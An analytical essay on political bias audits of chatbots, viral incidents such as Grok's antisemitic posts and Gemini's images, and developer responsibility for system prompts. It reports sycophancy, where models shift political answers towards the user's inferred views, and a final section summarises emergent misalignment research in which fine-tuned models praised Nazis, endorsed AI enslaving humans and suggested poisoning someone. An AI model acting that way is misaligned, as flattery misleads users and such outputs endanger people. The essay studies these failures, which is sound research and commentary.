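Paired requests, such as asking for an essay on each party's health policy, are closer to ordinary use and show whether a model takes equal care over both sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories, jokes and evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The scores for even-handedness were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 percent for Grok 4, 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Llama 4.

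Anthropic had an interest in the result, though two competitors scored slightly higher than its own models. When GPT-5 graded the same answers, it agreed with Claude's verdict 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 percent of the time. The two AI graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes gave credit for a polite, neutral answer that didn't do what the user had asked.

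Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and it found that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness.

An even-handedness score does not show which side a model favours. Llama 4's score of 66 percent shows only that it treated the sides unequally. A model could also write equally good essays for both parties and still give a left-wing answer whenever someone asked for its opinion.

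*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* uses a stricter version, with paired requests about different subjects, such as Islam and Christianity, or Obama and Reagan. When asked to attack each religion, GPT-5.5 gave a long list of Christianity's harms but declined to attack Islam and offered a narrower critique instead. It scored 38 percent for consistent tone and framing. Among the leading companies' models, Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest, with 47.4 percent, and the later Grok 4.3 scored lowest, with 25.2 percent. These scores are harder to interpret than Anthropic's, because Obama and Reagan had different records and a fair writer wouldn't describe them identically.

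### Ratings by the public

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions, on topics such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies. They then showed Americans anonymous answers in pairs and asked which way the answers slanted. They collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

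*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw this slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in models from seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second largest. Google's and DeepSeek's were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. People perceived OpenAI's o3 as left-leaning on 27 topics and neutral on three, according to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. They perceived Gemini 2.5 as left-leaning on six topics, right-leaning on three and neutral on 21, according to Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*.

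The researchers repeated the exercise in late summer 2025, soon after Grok's antisemitic posts. This time people rated Grok the most left-slanted of the five models, and they rated every model except Gemini noticeably left-wing. Hall reports this result in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* and calls it "quite surprising".

The agreement between the parties is the best feature of this design, because a slant that only Republicans saw might have reflected their own politics. But perceived slant isn't the same as error. Hall acknowledges that people may see an accurate answer as partisan and an inaccurate one as neutral. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing questions that depend mostly on values, so their results are weak evidence of how people would judge answers on climate science.

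### Scoring the arguments in longer answers

In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six models and recorded whether each answer gave left-wing arguments, right-wing ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports these results:

| Model | Only left-wing arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
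| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Just one of GPT-5.5's answers gave only right-wing arguments. Gemini gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers and Claude in 57 percent. Grok gave more purely right-wing answers than any other model, but it gave even more purely left-wing ones. Even Arya, which the right-wing network Gab advertises as "built with Christian values and conservative principles", argued from the left far more often than from the right.

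Testing whether a chatbot gives both sides measures something users encounter, but it rewards giving two sides even when one of them is bad. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini said it was up to each individual to decide. People mocked the answer, but a test that checks only for both sides could count it as balanced. In the Post's test, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for the United States conquering new territory.

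OpenAI's own evaluation, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), covers more kinds of bias. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for one-sided coverage, personal opinions, loaded language that echoes the user, dismissal of the user's view, and unjustified refusals. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst score was 0.138, for o3, and GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower than earlier models.

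OpenAI concluded that political bias in ChatGPT was infrequent and mild, and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all responses showed any. But that total includes responses about recipes, homework and code. If one response in a hundred were about politics, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 1 percent of the political ones.

The public and OpenAI's grader rated o3 very differently, though the results don't strictly conflict. The public's average slant rating for o3 was only −0.17, with negative scores meaning a slant towards the Democrats. Its answers therefore probably leaned slightly left on nearly every topic, which a grader meant to catch serious faults could easily miss. Hall sees a basic problem in companies using their own models as judges, because the judge may have the same blind spots and the public has little reason to trust it.

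Other companies' models aren't neutral judges either. In *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), three models scored role-play scenarios from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The judges first scored a deliberately balanced answer, giving it 15.5 on average. Seven of the eight models tested then scored between about 25 and 39, and Grok scored −7.8, which was not significantly different from zero. If 15.5 is the real centre of the scale, the seven lean left less than they appear to, and Grok is further to the right. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models classifying news articles showed a similar tendency, often labelling neutral ones as left-leaning.

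### How the same models rank on different tests

Three of these audits produce very different rankings:

| Company | Political Compass Test, April 2026 (−2 is furthest left) | Even-handedness, November 2025 | Only left-wing arguments, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | −1.23 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| DeepSeek | −1.23 (R1) | not tested | 70% (V4 Pro) |
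| Anthropic | −1.10 to −1.18 (Sonnet 4.5) | 94% (Sonnet 4.5) | 43% (Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | −1.10 to −1.18 (GPT-5) | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
| Meta | −0.42 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) | not tested |
| xAI | not tested | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |

Llama 4 was the closest to the centre on the quiz and the least even-handed with paired requests. Gemini tied for the furthest left on the quiz, where it had to choose an answer, but was the most even-handed with paired requests, where its answers were open-ended. The columns cover different versions of Gemini, which may explain some of the contrast. But the contrast is also what one would expect if Google had trained Gemini to present both sides without changing which side it picks when it must choose.

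The question of which chatbot is the most left-wing therefore has no single answer. The right-hand column matters most to someone asking a chatbot to explain a controversy, but the left-hand column may be more relevant to a company that uses a model to approve or reject thousands of comments.

### How answers change with the person asking

Törnberg and Schimmel also tested whether an audit's result depends only on the model. They asked the six models the 500 most partisan Pew questions again, sometimes adding a sentence about the person asking. Without that sentence, the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. After "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", they were closer to Democrats on only 14 to 43 percent, so all six had moved right of centre. When the person was introduced as a progressive Democrat, the figure rose to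 between 85 and 93 percent.

The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what it infers the user believes. The shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left, measured by Wasserstein distance. Some of that difference arises because a model that already sides with Democrats on three quarters of the questions has much more room to move right than left.

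A plain list of survey questions may already imply a liberal asker. Asked to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of responses. They said 75 percent of the time that this person wanted the answer Democrats prefer, and 11 percent of the time that the person wanted the Republican one. If so, part of the leftward lean in ordinary audits would come from the models tailoring their answers to the auditor.

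That is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. A left-leaning model might pick the left-wing answer as the one the asker wants for the same reason it gives that answer itself. "As a conservative Republican" can also be read as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that a committed model should have resisted, but the models that started furthest left moved furthest right. The correlation is 0.80, but with six models it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and models that started further left also had more room to move.

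On the 30 most partisan questions, the models gave a student doing civics homework almost the same answers as they gave an anonymous asker. Their answers to "an ordinary American" and a retiree were slightly further right, but by less than a tenth of the shift for a conservative Republican. So most people who don't reveal their politics will probably get the left-leaning answer, whether or not they are researchers.

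OpenAI's evaluation seems to show the opposite asymmetry, since angry liberal questions pulled its models away from objectivity more than angry conservative ones did. Both results can be true if a model starts somewhat left of centre and moves an equal distance towards each user, because the liberal then gets a very slanted answer and the conservative a fairly central one.

Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, also makes screenshots harder to interpret. A conservative who asks for a poem about Trump from a new account gets the default answer, because the chatbot has no information about him. Another conservative who has been complaining about liberals for an hour may get an answer that seems to show the opposite political leaning, even though both screenshots can be genuine.

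### Conversations in which users reveal their politics

In ordinary use, people rarely tell a chatbot which party they support, so Timoneda had scripted users reveal their views gradually over seven messages, then ask a political question and press twice for a direct answer. The experiment covered six systems and 7,500 conversations about abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless comparison, pineapple on pizza. Two models scored the answers, and Timoneda counted a refusal to take a position as a result in itself.

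GPT-5.5 declined to take a position on abortion in only 7 percent of its answers, while the other five systems declined in 76 to 100 percent. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones, on a scale where 10 means legal in all cases. This effect is milder than the one Törnberg and Schimmel found, since conservatives got a compromise rather than their own view.

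Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. Those positions were moderate on average, so a test that measured only their direction would miss the difference. Grok 4.3 also refused most of the time. When it did answer, its answers to strongly conservative users were almost totally opposed to abortion (0.07), while its answers to strongly liberal users were near the middle (4.05).

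The figures for Claude come from only 65 answers and those for Grok from only 122, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 served as judges as well as subjects. But every system readily agreed with users about pizza, including the ones that refused to discuss abortion. This suggests that their political restraint comes from their developers' choices rather than an inability to adapt.

Many audits score a refusal as a moderate answer. Under that scoring, Google's Gemma, an open model that refused every abortion question, would look the same as a chatbot that gives liberals a liberal answer and conservatives a conservative one. Both would average near the centre, even if the second chatbot never gave anyone a moderate answer.

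### The incidents and the nearest audits

An audit is most useful for judging an incident if it took place at about the same time. Brookings mentions one such audit of ChatGPT, a paper from January 2023, the month before the Trump poem became famous. In it, researchers in Munich and Hamburg concluded that ChatGPT was left-libertarian.

The audits closest in date to Gemini's pictures of February 2024 are less satisfactory. The National Pulse's *AI Political Bias Tracker*, an undated article on a right-wing site, reports that Maxim Lott's Tracking AI project gave the Political Compass Test to several chatbots. All leaned left, and Google's Bard was "one of the most extreme-left models". The article covers Grok, which launched in late 2023, and calls Gemini by its old name, Bard, so these results probably date from the few months before the pictures. AllSides' *A.I. IS left-wing and biased against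 conservatives, study confirms* (2024) describes a study from the summer of 2024 in which all 24 models, including Gemini, gave largely progressive answers.

| Incident | What the viral reading predicted | Nearest audit | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's poems, early 2023 | Left; no clear claim about rank | January 2023 study: left-libertarian | Direction: yes. Rank: untested |
| Gemini's pictures, February 2024 | Left, and further left than rivals | Tracking AI, about the turn of 2024: Bard among the furthest left | Direction: yes. Rank: probably |
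| Meta AI's denials, July 2024 | Left; no clear claim about rank | Tracking AI: Llama 2 left, like all the others | Direction: yes, but the cause was a rule about one event |
| Alexa's praise of Harris, September 2024 | Left; no clear claim about rank | None of these audits tested Alexa | Unknown |
| DeepSeek's refusals, January 2025 | Loyal to the Chinese government | Public ratings, spring 2025: near neutral on American issues | Not comparable |
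| Grok's altered prompts, February and May 2025 | Right, in line with Musk | Public ratings, spring 2025: xAI second furthest left | No |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Far right, and furthest right of all | Public ratings, late summer 2025: Grok furthest left of five | No |

All 24 models in the 2024 study leaned left, so anyone who guessed "left" about a chatbot without seeing a single screenshot would have been right every time. The table seems to support people who read the incidents as signs of left-wing bias, and their general suspicion was correct, but the poems and pictures added almost nothing to that guess. People who inferred from Meta AI's silence about the shooting that it leaned left were right about the lean, but the silence had a different cause.

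Rank is a harder test, because only one chatbot can be the furthest left. The claim that this was Gemini held up fairly well at first, if the tracker is reliable. Grok's incidents also implied something harder to get right, that Grok was on the opposite side from the other chatbots, and the public's ratings in 2025 contradicted this.

### Retuning after a scandal

Companies change their products after a scandal, so a later audit may be testing a very different product. By the spring of 2025, people rated Google's models the least slanted of all, and by 2026 Gemini gave both sides almost every time. The critics of 2024 may have been wrong about Gemini, or they may have been right and Google responded. Google's promise of structural changes, and Sergey Brin's admission that its text answers leaned left, make the second explanation more likely. Audits from before a scandal don't have this problem,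 so the tracker's result for Bard is valuable despite its weak source.

Public ratings of Grok from before and after July 2025 both put it on the left. xAI changed Grok several times that month, so in principle it could have swung to the far right and back between the two surveys, but a tendency that lasts a few days is not a stable leaning. The surveys are good evidence that Grok had no lasting far-right outlook in 2025, but they can't show what it would have answered on 8 July.

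The New York Times came closest to recreating earlier versions of Grok. It restored the old prompts that xAI had published, but it couldn't restore anything unpublished, such as earlier weights.

Models also change when there hasn't been a recent scandal. Timoneda had saved conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026 and repeated them with Grok 4.3 in July. On abortion, Grok 3 had mostly refused to answer, but when it did answer it agreed with users on both sides, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives but no longer with liberals. If refusals count as moderate, the two versions average 5.10 and 4.72, so an ordinary audit would have found almost no change. Grok 3 is no longer available to test, so Timoneda could make the comparison only by using the saved conversations.

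By mid-2026, Grok fitted its viral reputation as right-wing better than it had when it gained that reputation. In the Post's test, it gave more right-wing answers than its rivals and took a purely right-wing position on transgender rights, but it still gave left-wing answers more often overall. Its scores in *PoliticsBench* varied more from scenario to scenario than those of any other model, so its average doesn't reflect its strong positions on both sides. These results don't show that the people who called Grok right-wing in July 2025 were correct about the product they were using.

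Favorable results call for the same caution, because a company can publish a high score for even-handedness and release a new model a month later. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* ranked one version of Grok at the top of the leading models and another at the bottom, so anyone citing a score should always name the version tested.

### Whether pictures and hate speech belong on a left-right scale

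These audits average a model's answers to questions on subjects such as taxes, guns and abortion. Gemini's pictures resulted from prompt rewriting, so a score for its text answers does very little to explain why it drew Black Vikings, though it can support complaints about text answers, such as the one about misgendering. Some audits do test images. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) used a multimodal test, meaning one not limited to text, and found that ChatGPT's values differed from the average American's. For Gemini, the closest equivalent would be to request hundreds of historical scenes and count the errors against each group.

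Praise of Hitler isn't just a more extreme form of conservatism. A conservative answer about taxes and an antisemitic remark may both count as "right-wing", but a model can readily produce one and reject the other. In Timoneda's experiment, Grok 4.3 sided with conservatives on abortion but condemned Nazism, the subject that had made it infamous, in every conversation, even with users who had expressed sympathy for it. It did adapt to users who doubted climate change, averaging 6.78 with the strongest sceptics on a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, against 9.64 with users who had revealed nothing.

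Averages can also hide rare events. Suppose a chatbot produces a hateful reply once in every 10,000 answers. An audit of 1,540 questions would have about an 86 percent chance of finding none, but if the chatbot answered a million posts a day, it would produce about a hundred hateful replies daily. The audit's left-of-centre average and the hateful screenshots would then both accurately describe the same chatbot.

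In practice, an audit is even more likely to miss this kind of failure, because auditors ask survey questions in clean conversations, while Grok's worst replies came in threads full of antisemites. A test for such failures would put the bot into thousands of hostile threads and count how often its replies were antisemitic too.

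## Whether blaming a system prompt clears the developer

An audit can show that a chatbot leans left, but not whether anyone is to blame for what it posted on a particular day. After Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated replies, and again after it praised Hitler, xAI blamed its instructions. Google and Amazon also blamed something other than the underlying model for Gemini's pictures and Alexa's praise of Harris, though Amazon's fault was a missing rule. People tend to accept or reject this excuse as a whole, but it involves four separate questions:

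1. Is the causal claim true?
2. Who wrote the instruction, and what was it for?
3. Would the same instruction have had the same effect on another model?
4. Should testing or review have caught the problem?

A company can correctly blame a system prompt and still have written the instruction on purpose or released it carelessly. xAI's claim that the July fault was "independent of the underlying language model" addresses the cause, but it doesn't explain what the old instructions were meant to achieve or why nobody noticed the fault sooner.

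### The case against the excuse

A system prompt is an odd thing for a developer to blame, because the developer wrote it. When a model picks up a leaning in training, the company can plausibly say it didn't know, as OpenAI did about the Trump poem, because nobody reads all the documents and ratings used in training. But anyone who adds a sentence to a system prompt knows what it says. The prompt is therefore usually the clearest evidence of what a developer wants. This also matters for US policy, since President Trump's July 2025 order focuses on what developers "intentionally encode".

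Techdirt argues that Grok's transformation that month "wasn't accidental". That is true of the public instruction to allow politically incorrect claims, which xAI added deliberately, and of the conservative answers that followed. It is less clearly true of the praise of Hitler, which xAI attributes to old instructions that had returned by mistake. Even if that account is true, only the return of the instructions was accidental, because someone at xAI had earlier written that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

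*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes chatbot instructions that a person writes by hand from those that software builds from a user's past conversations and then optimises. Others can hold a person responsible for instructions they wrote by hand, but nobody has clearly written the ones built by software. The Grok instructions were almost certainly handwritten. Gemini's are a mixed case, because Google's engineers apparently wrote a preamble on diversity and a language model then learned from examples based on it.

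Critics also point to repeated incidents. In the "brides in the bath" trial of 1915, George Joseph Smith claimed that his wife had fainted in the bath and drowned, and the court allowed evidence that two of his other wives had died the same way. The reasoning, which lawyers call the doctrine of chances, is that one such accident is believable but three are too unlikely to be a coincidence.

Grok had three political scandals over its instructions in less than five months, yet xAI called the last one an isolated incident, according to The Decoder. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *No, Grok, No* that "three (escalating) times is enemy action".

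The comparison is weaker than it looks, because healthy people very rarely drown in the bath, while a badly run company often makes mistakes. Repetition is strong evidence that xAI took too little care, particularly after it promised better review in May, but weaker evidence that it acted deliberately.

All three faults pushed Grok towards Musk's side of politics or beyond it. If such faults were independent and equally likely to push in either direction, the chance of this would be one in eight (½ × ½ × ½). That is suggestive, but the same pattern could arise without any orders from Musk.

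### Intended and unintended results

The best defence is that a developer can want an instruction without wanting everything that follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this distinction with two bombers. One kills civilians to break the enemy's will, and the other attacks a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. The number of deaths may be the same, but only the first bomber intends them. Defenders of the doctrine think this can make the first attack wrong and the second permissible.

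One test of whether a developer intended a chatbot's bad output is whether the developer would have been disappointed if it had never appeared. Google wanted varied pictures of mechanics and dog walkers, and would have got everything it wanted without any pictures of Black Nazi soldiers. xAI wanted blunt, engaging replies, and praise of Hitler did nothing for that aim. But the February instruction told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Its author wanted the result that users objected to, since the instruction would have failed if Grok had kept using those sources.

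A critic can reply that some results are too close to the instruction to count as side effects. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and haven't solved it. If a company tells a chatbot not to worry about offending people, it can hardly claim to be surprised by offensive posts. Sean Goedecke, in a partial defence of xAI, calls the July incident "a failure of degree, not of kind", conceding that Musk wanted Grok to be more right-wing, though not as right-wing as it became.

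Double effect doesn't excuse every unintended harm either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who cause a harm they foresee also need a good enough reason for it, and that plausible versions of the doctrine require them to minimize it. A doctor can't justify treating kidney stone pain with a lethal dose of morphine by calling the death a side effect. Michael Walzer argues that people who foresee such harm must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce it. For a chatbot company, that would usually mean delaying a release to test it.

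In English criminal law, someone who foresees a harm but doesn't want it is reckless, and someone who should have foreseen it but didn't is negligent. These terms are useful here even if none of the incidents was a crime. Google was reckless if Solana's sources are right that the Gemini team knew about the errors before launch, and probably negligent if they are wrong. There is no public evidence that anyone at xAI foresaw the posts about Hitler, so negligence is the better-supported charge against xAI.

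Research by Joshua Knobe shows that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. This may partly explain why many conservatives thought Gemini's pictures were planned and many of Musk's critics thought the same of Grok's posts.

### What a quick reversal shows

Companies often cite the speed of their repairs. Amazon changed Alexa's answers in about two hours, Google paused Gemini's pictures within days, and xAI removed the February instruction soon after users found it. A quick repair is some evidence about a company's aims. If Google had wanted people to believe that Vikings were Black, it would have had a reason to defend the pictures.

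Removing the output quickly is weak evidence that a company didn't want it, because a company that did would also remove it once the embarrassment did enough damage. Speed is stronger evidence when the company acts before an outcry. What a company later restores can be better evidence of its intent than what it removes. xAI deleted the permission to be politically incorrect on 8 July, but the prompt it published after its apology included a similar permission, and by then it had added measures against hate speech. This suggests that xAI wanted politically incorrect answers but not praise of Hitler.

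A repair also matters differently in court. DAC Beachcroft describes a German case about AI Overviews, Google's summaries above its search results. The defendant argued that there was no risk of repetition because, after a revision, the disputed text no longer appeared for the same search terms. The publishers who had sued disagreed. That argument concerns whether a court needs to prevent a repeat, and doesn't settle who was responsible the first time.

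### Responsibility without intent

If responsibility always required a guilty intention, companies could escape it by letting software do things nobody had specifically planned. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) recommends objective standards to avoid this. A court would compare conduct with what the law expects of a reasonable person, without looking for a state of mind inside the program. In a shorter version of the argument, Ayres and Balkin add that the programs are not the responsible actors.

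*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without treating the system as a person. These factors could help a court attribute conduct to a company when no employee had planned it. They don't help much with these incidents, where the dispute is about what employees wanted.

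A company might also say that it couldn't have foreseen the harm because the path from the instruction to the output was obscure. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that this reasoning puts responsibility in the wrong place. The article is about personal injuries caused by autonomous AI agents, but the idea also applies to what chatbots say. xAI only needed to predict that a bot told to match the tone of posts on X would sometimes match vile ones, not that Grok would call itself MechaHitler.

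According to an order of the Landgericht Hamburg, the city's regional court, Grok told a user on 6 August 2025 that Campact, a German campaign group, got a high share of its money from federal funds. This was false. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* reports that the court issued a preliminary injunction on 23 September barring xAI from spreading the claim through Grok's account. German courts can issue such orders without finding that anyone meant harm, so blaming a faulty prompt would probably not have helped xAI, but the order is also a milder judgment than a finding of blame.

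### Whether testing would have found the faults

Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech told 404 Media in May that if a hidden instruction was the cause, xAI had released it without enough testing. Mowshowitz made the same point about the July incident, writing that xAI should have tested such changes first even if its intentions were innocent. Futurism quotes Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, who called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible" and complained that it had published no safety tests for Grok. Barak works for a competitor, but anyone can check whether xAI had published such tests.

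How much testing would have been enough depends on how common the fault was. If a share p of replies shows the fault, the chance that n test replies include at least one example is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If the May instruction affected one reply in ten, a test of fifty ordinary posts would have had a more than 99 percent chance of detecting it. If the July fault appeared in one reply in a thousand, the same test would have had only about a 5 percent chance. Both rates are invented, but the difference is realistic because the May fault appeared under posts about baseball and streaming services, while most of the July posts came in hostile threads.

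Finding the July fault therefore required a special test, using threads full of bigotry. That would have been an obvious test for a bot that replies to strangers on X. xAI ran a similar one afterwards, when it tried the repaired system on the threads that had caused the trouble.

Ordinary testing wouldn't have helped in February, when the instruction worked as its author intended. A second employee needed to read it and object.

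### The same political instructions in seven models

Training is part of the cause if only one company's model responds badly to an instruction, but the model hardly matters if the instruction would have the same effect on any model. Bućan and colleagues ran the largest relevant experiment in May 2026, using models from seven companies, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3.

The researchers replaced each model's system prompt with one of 12 personas, each 70 to 250 words long and written mostly as "You believe" and "You hold that". Each persona was economically left-wing, economically right-wing, socially libertarian or socially authoritarian, at one of three strengths from moderate to radical. Each model then answered 70 political statements with one of five levels of agreement, ten times per persona and ten times without one, giving 63,700 answers in total.

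The researchers split the variation in the answers into parts. The share that goes with the persona, for example, is:

$$\eta^2_{\text{persona}} = \frac{SS_{\text{persona}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

SS stands for a sum of squared differences from the average. The results for the two main political scales were:

| Source of the variation | Economic scale | Social scale |
|---|---|---|
| Persona in the system prompt | 88.2% | 93.1% |
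| Which model answered | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| How a particular model responded to a particular persona | 8.4% | 5.1% |

On a separate scale from authority (0) to liberty (100), the most authoritarian persona moved the models' average score from about 56 to about 6, and all seven models crossed the midpoint. So a strong enough instruction can override a model's initial political leaning. This supports the companies' claim that a prompt can have dramatic effects without changing the model.

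Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages partly reflect their choice of personas that were far apart. Sakhawat and colleagues instead kept the persona fixed and changed the wording of the questions, and found that the choice of model explained more than 90 percent of the variation. The consultant roles that Bianchi and colleagues put in the system prompt had little effect on most models. The personas in the seven-model experiment may have had more effect because they were longer and told a model in detail what to believe.

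Models respond more alike to an extreme persona instruction than to a moderate one. For each pair of models, the researchers compared which answers changed and by how much. The average correlations between these patterns ranged from 0.34 to 0.46 with moderate personas and from 0.66 to 0.81 with the most extreme ones.

The three lines that xAI blamed in July are mild by this standard. They are about tone and engagement, and don't tell Grok to believe anything. If the pattern carries over, their effect depends on the model. That is far from certain, because a multiple-choice questionnaire is very different from a thread on X, and none of the personas involved an instruction to hate Jews.

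Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, which would give the three lines and the original threads to Grok and several rival models. In the notation used earlier for the July posts, with ℓ for the three lines and s for the rest of the system prompt, the effect of the lines on a model is:

$$\Delta_w = P_w(\text{hateful reply} \mid s + \ell, t, q) - P_w(\text{hateful reply} \mid s, t, q)$$

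If Δ were about the same for every model, xAI could fairly say that the model made no difference. If Δ were large for Grok and close to zero for the others, the system prompt lines would still have triggered the posts, but Grok's training would have made those posts possible.

Mowshowitz was "very confident" that adding the public line about political incorrectness to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything like this. That was an experienced user's untested guess, and it covered only the public line because xAI hadn't yet disclosed the others. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, later compared how six chatbots handled antisemitic and extremist material. Claude scored highest, with 80, and Grok scored lowest, according to Tom's Guide. This makes it more plausible that Grok was unusually vulnerable, but the scores are for later versions and whole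 products, so they can't separate the model's effect from the rest of the product's.

The evidence is better for image generators. Wan and colleagues showed that instructions to depict diverse people also made DALL-E 3's historical images less accurate, so Gemini's errors didn't have to come from something unique to Google's model.

### Emergent misalignment

Another possibility is that the fault was in the model, although nobody had trained it to praise Nazis. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how researchers at the nonprofit Truthful AI discovered by accident that this can happen. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had a security hole. None of the examples was about politics. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised the Nazis, said that AIs should enslave humans, and suggested that a woman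 tired of her husband bake him muffins containing antifreeze.

The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly elsewhere. The retrained model gave such answers 20 percent of the time on selected questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set, while the ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. Even models from one company can react very differently to the same training. GPT-3.5 Turbo was affected less often, and the smaller GPT-4o mini was affected only when the researchers asked it for code.

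*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. The team compared the model's internal activity before and after training and found patterns that resembled characters. The most influential one, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o behave badly, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better.

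In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did something similar with four open models. Strengthening a single pattern produced bad behaviour in up to 62 percent of answers. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Apparently, a model can learn a villain's character from ordinary web text, and a small amount of later training can bring it out.

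*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* disputes this interpretation, arguing that the retrained model has lost its inhibitions rather than turned evil. That would fit Grok's behaviour in July, which looked like a general loss of restraint. On either interpretation, though, the training has changed the model.

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) come closest to what Musk was trying to do, because they trained a model to be more political using material that looked harmless. They trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, defensible, right-leaning answers, and other copies on left-leaning answers or on conversations about music in the voice of a conservative country fan.

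The training changed answers on subjects it had never covered. When the researchers asked open questions, such as what the model thought about a particular group of people, the original GPT-4.1 never gave extreme answers. The copy trained on right-leaning economics gave them 28 percent of the time, and the country fan 51 percent. The left-leaning copy became more open to political violence, and one trained on workplace advice with a progressive slant endorsed disruptive "direct action" against fascists. The right-leaning economics training moved Google's Gemma 3 an average of only 0.04 to the right on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.19 for GPT-4.1.

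Training a model to prefer certain sports teams can change its answers to political questions. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes training a Qwen model to support either coastal or southern American teams. The answers of both versions changed, but the changes had no clear explanation.

Graham and colleagues also compared training with prompting by putting five of the training examples in the system prompt of the unchanged model. This reproduced most of the effect of training on new economics questions, but much less of it on other subjects, especially for the right-leaning version. Examples of insecure code in the prompt also failed to produce the broad misbehaviour that training on such code had caused. Prompts can change a model's politics, but in these experiments they were much less effective than training at bringing out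 extreme views on unrelated subjects.

In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University, thought that a change in training would explain Grok's posts better than a system prompt. He said that relying only on one line in a prompt to keep Grok from Nazi rhetoric would be like attaching a plane's wings "with duct tape".

### What this implies for "independent of the underlying model"

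None of these experiments shows that Grok had emergent misalignment. xAI hasn't said that it trained Grok on the replies to Musk's request for politically incorrect facts. Wang and colleagues found that training on text written by people caused broad misbehaviour only when the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent. The prompting experiments also had no equivalent of the thread full of antisemites, which may have supplied the extremism that a prompt alone wouldn't.

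The experiments do weaken two arguments in xAI's favour, however. Grok's other answers that week were mostly conventional, but that doesn't rule out a fault in the model, because a misaligned GPT-4o also gave acceptable answers about 94 percent of the time on the larger set of questions. Grok's quick recovery doesn't rule one out either. Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 harmless examples to undo the misbehaviour caused by insecure code, so a company could repair a model without long retraining.

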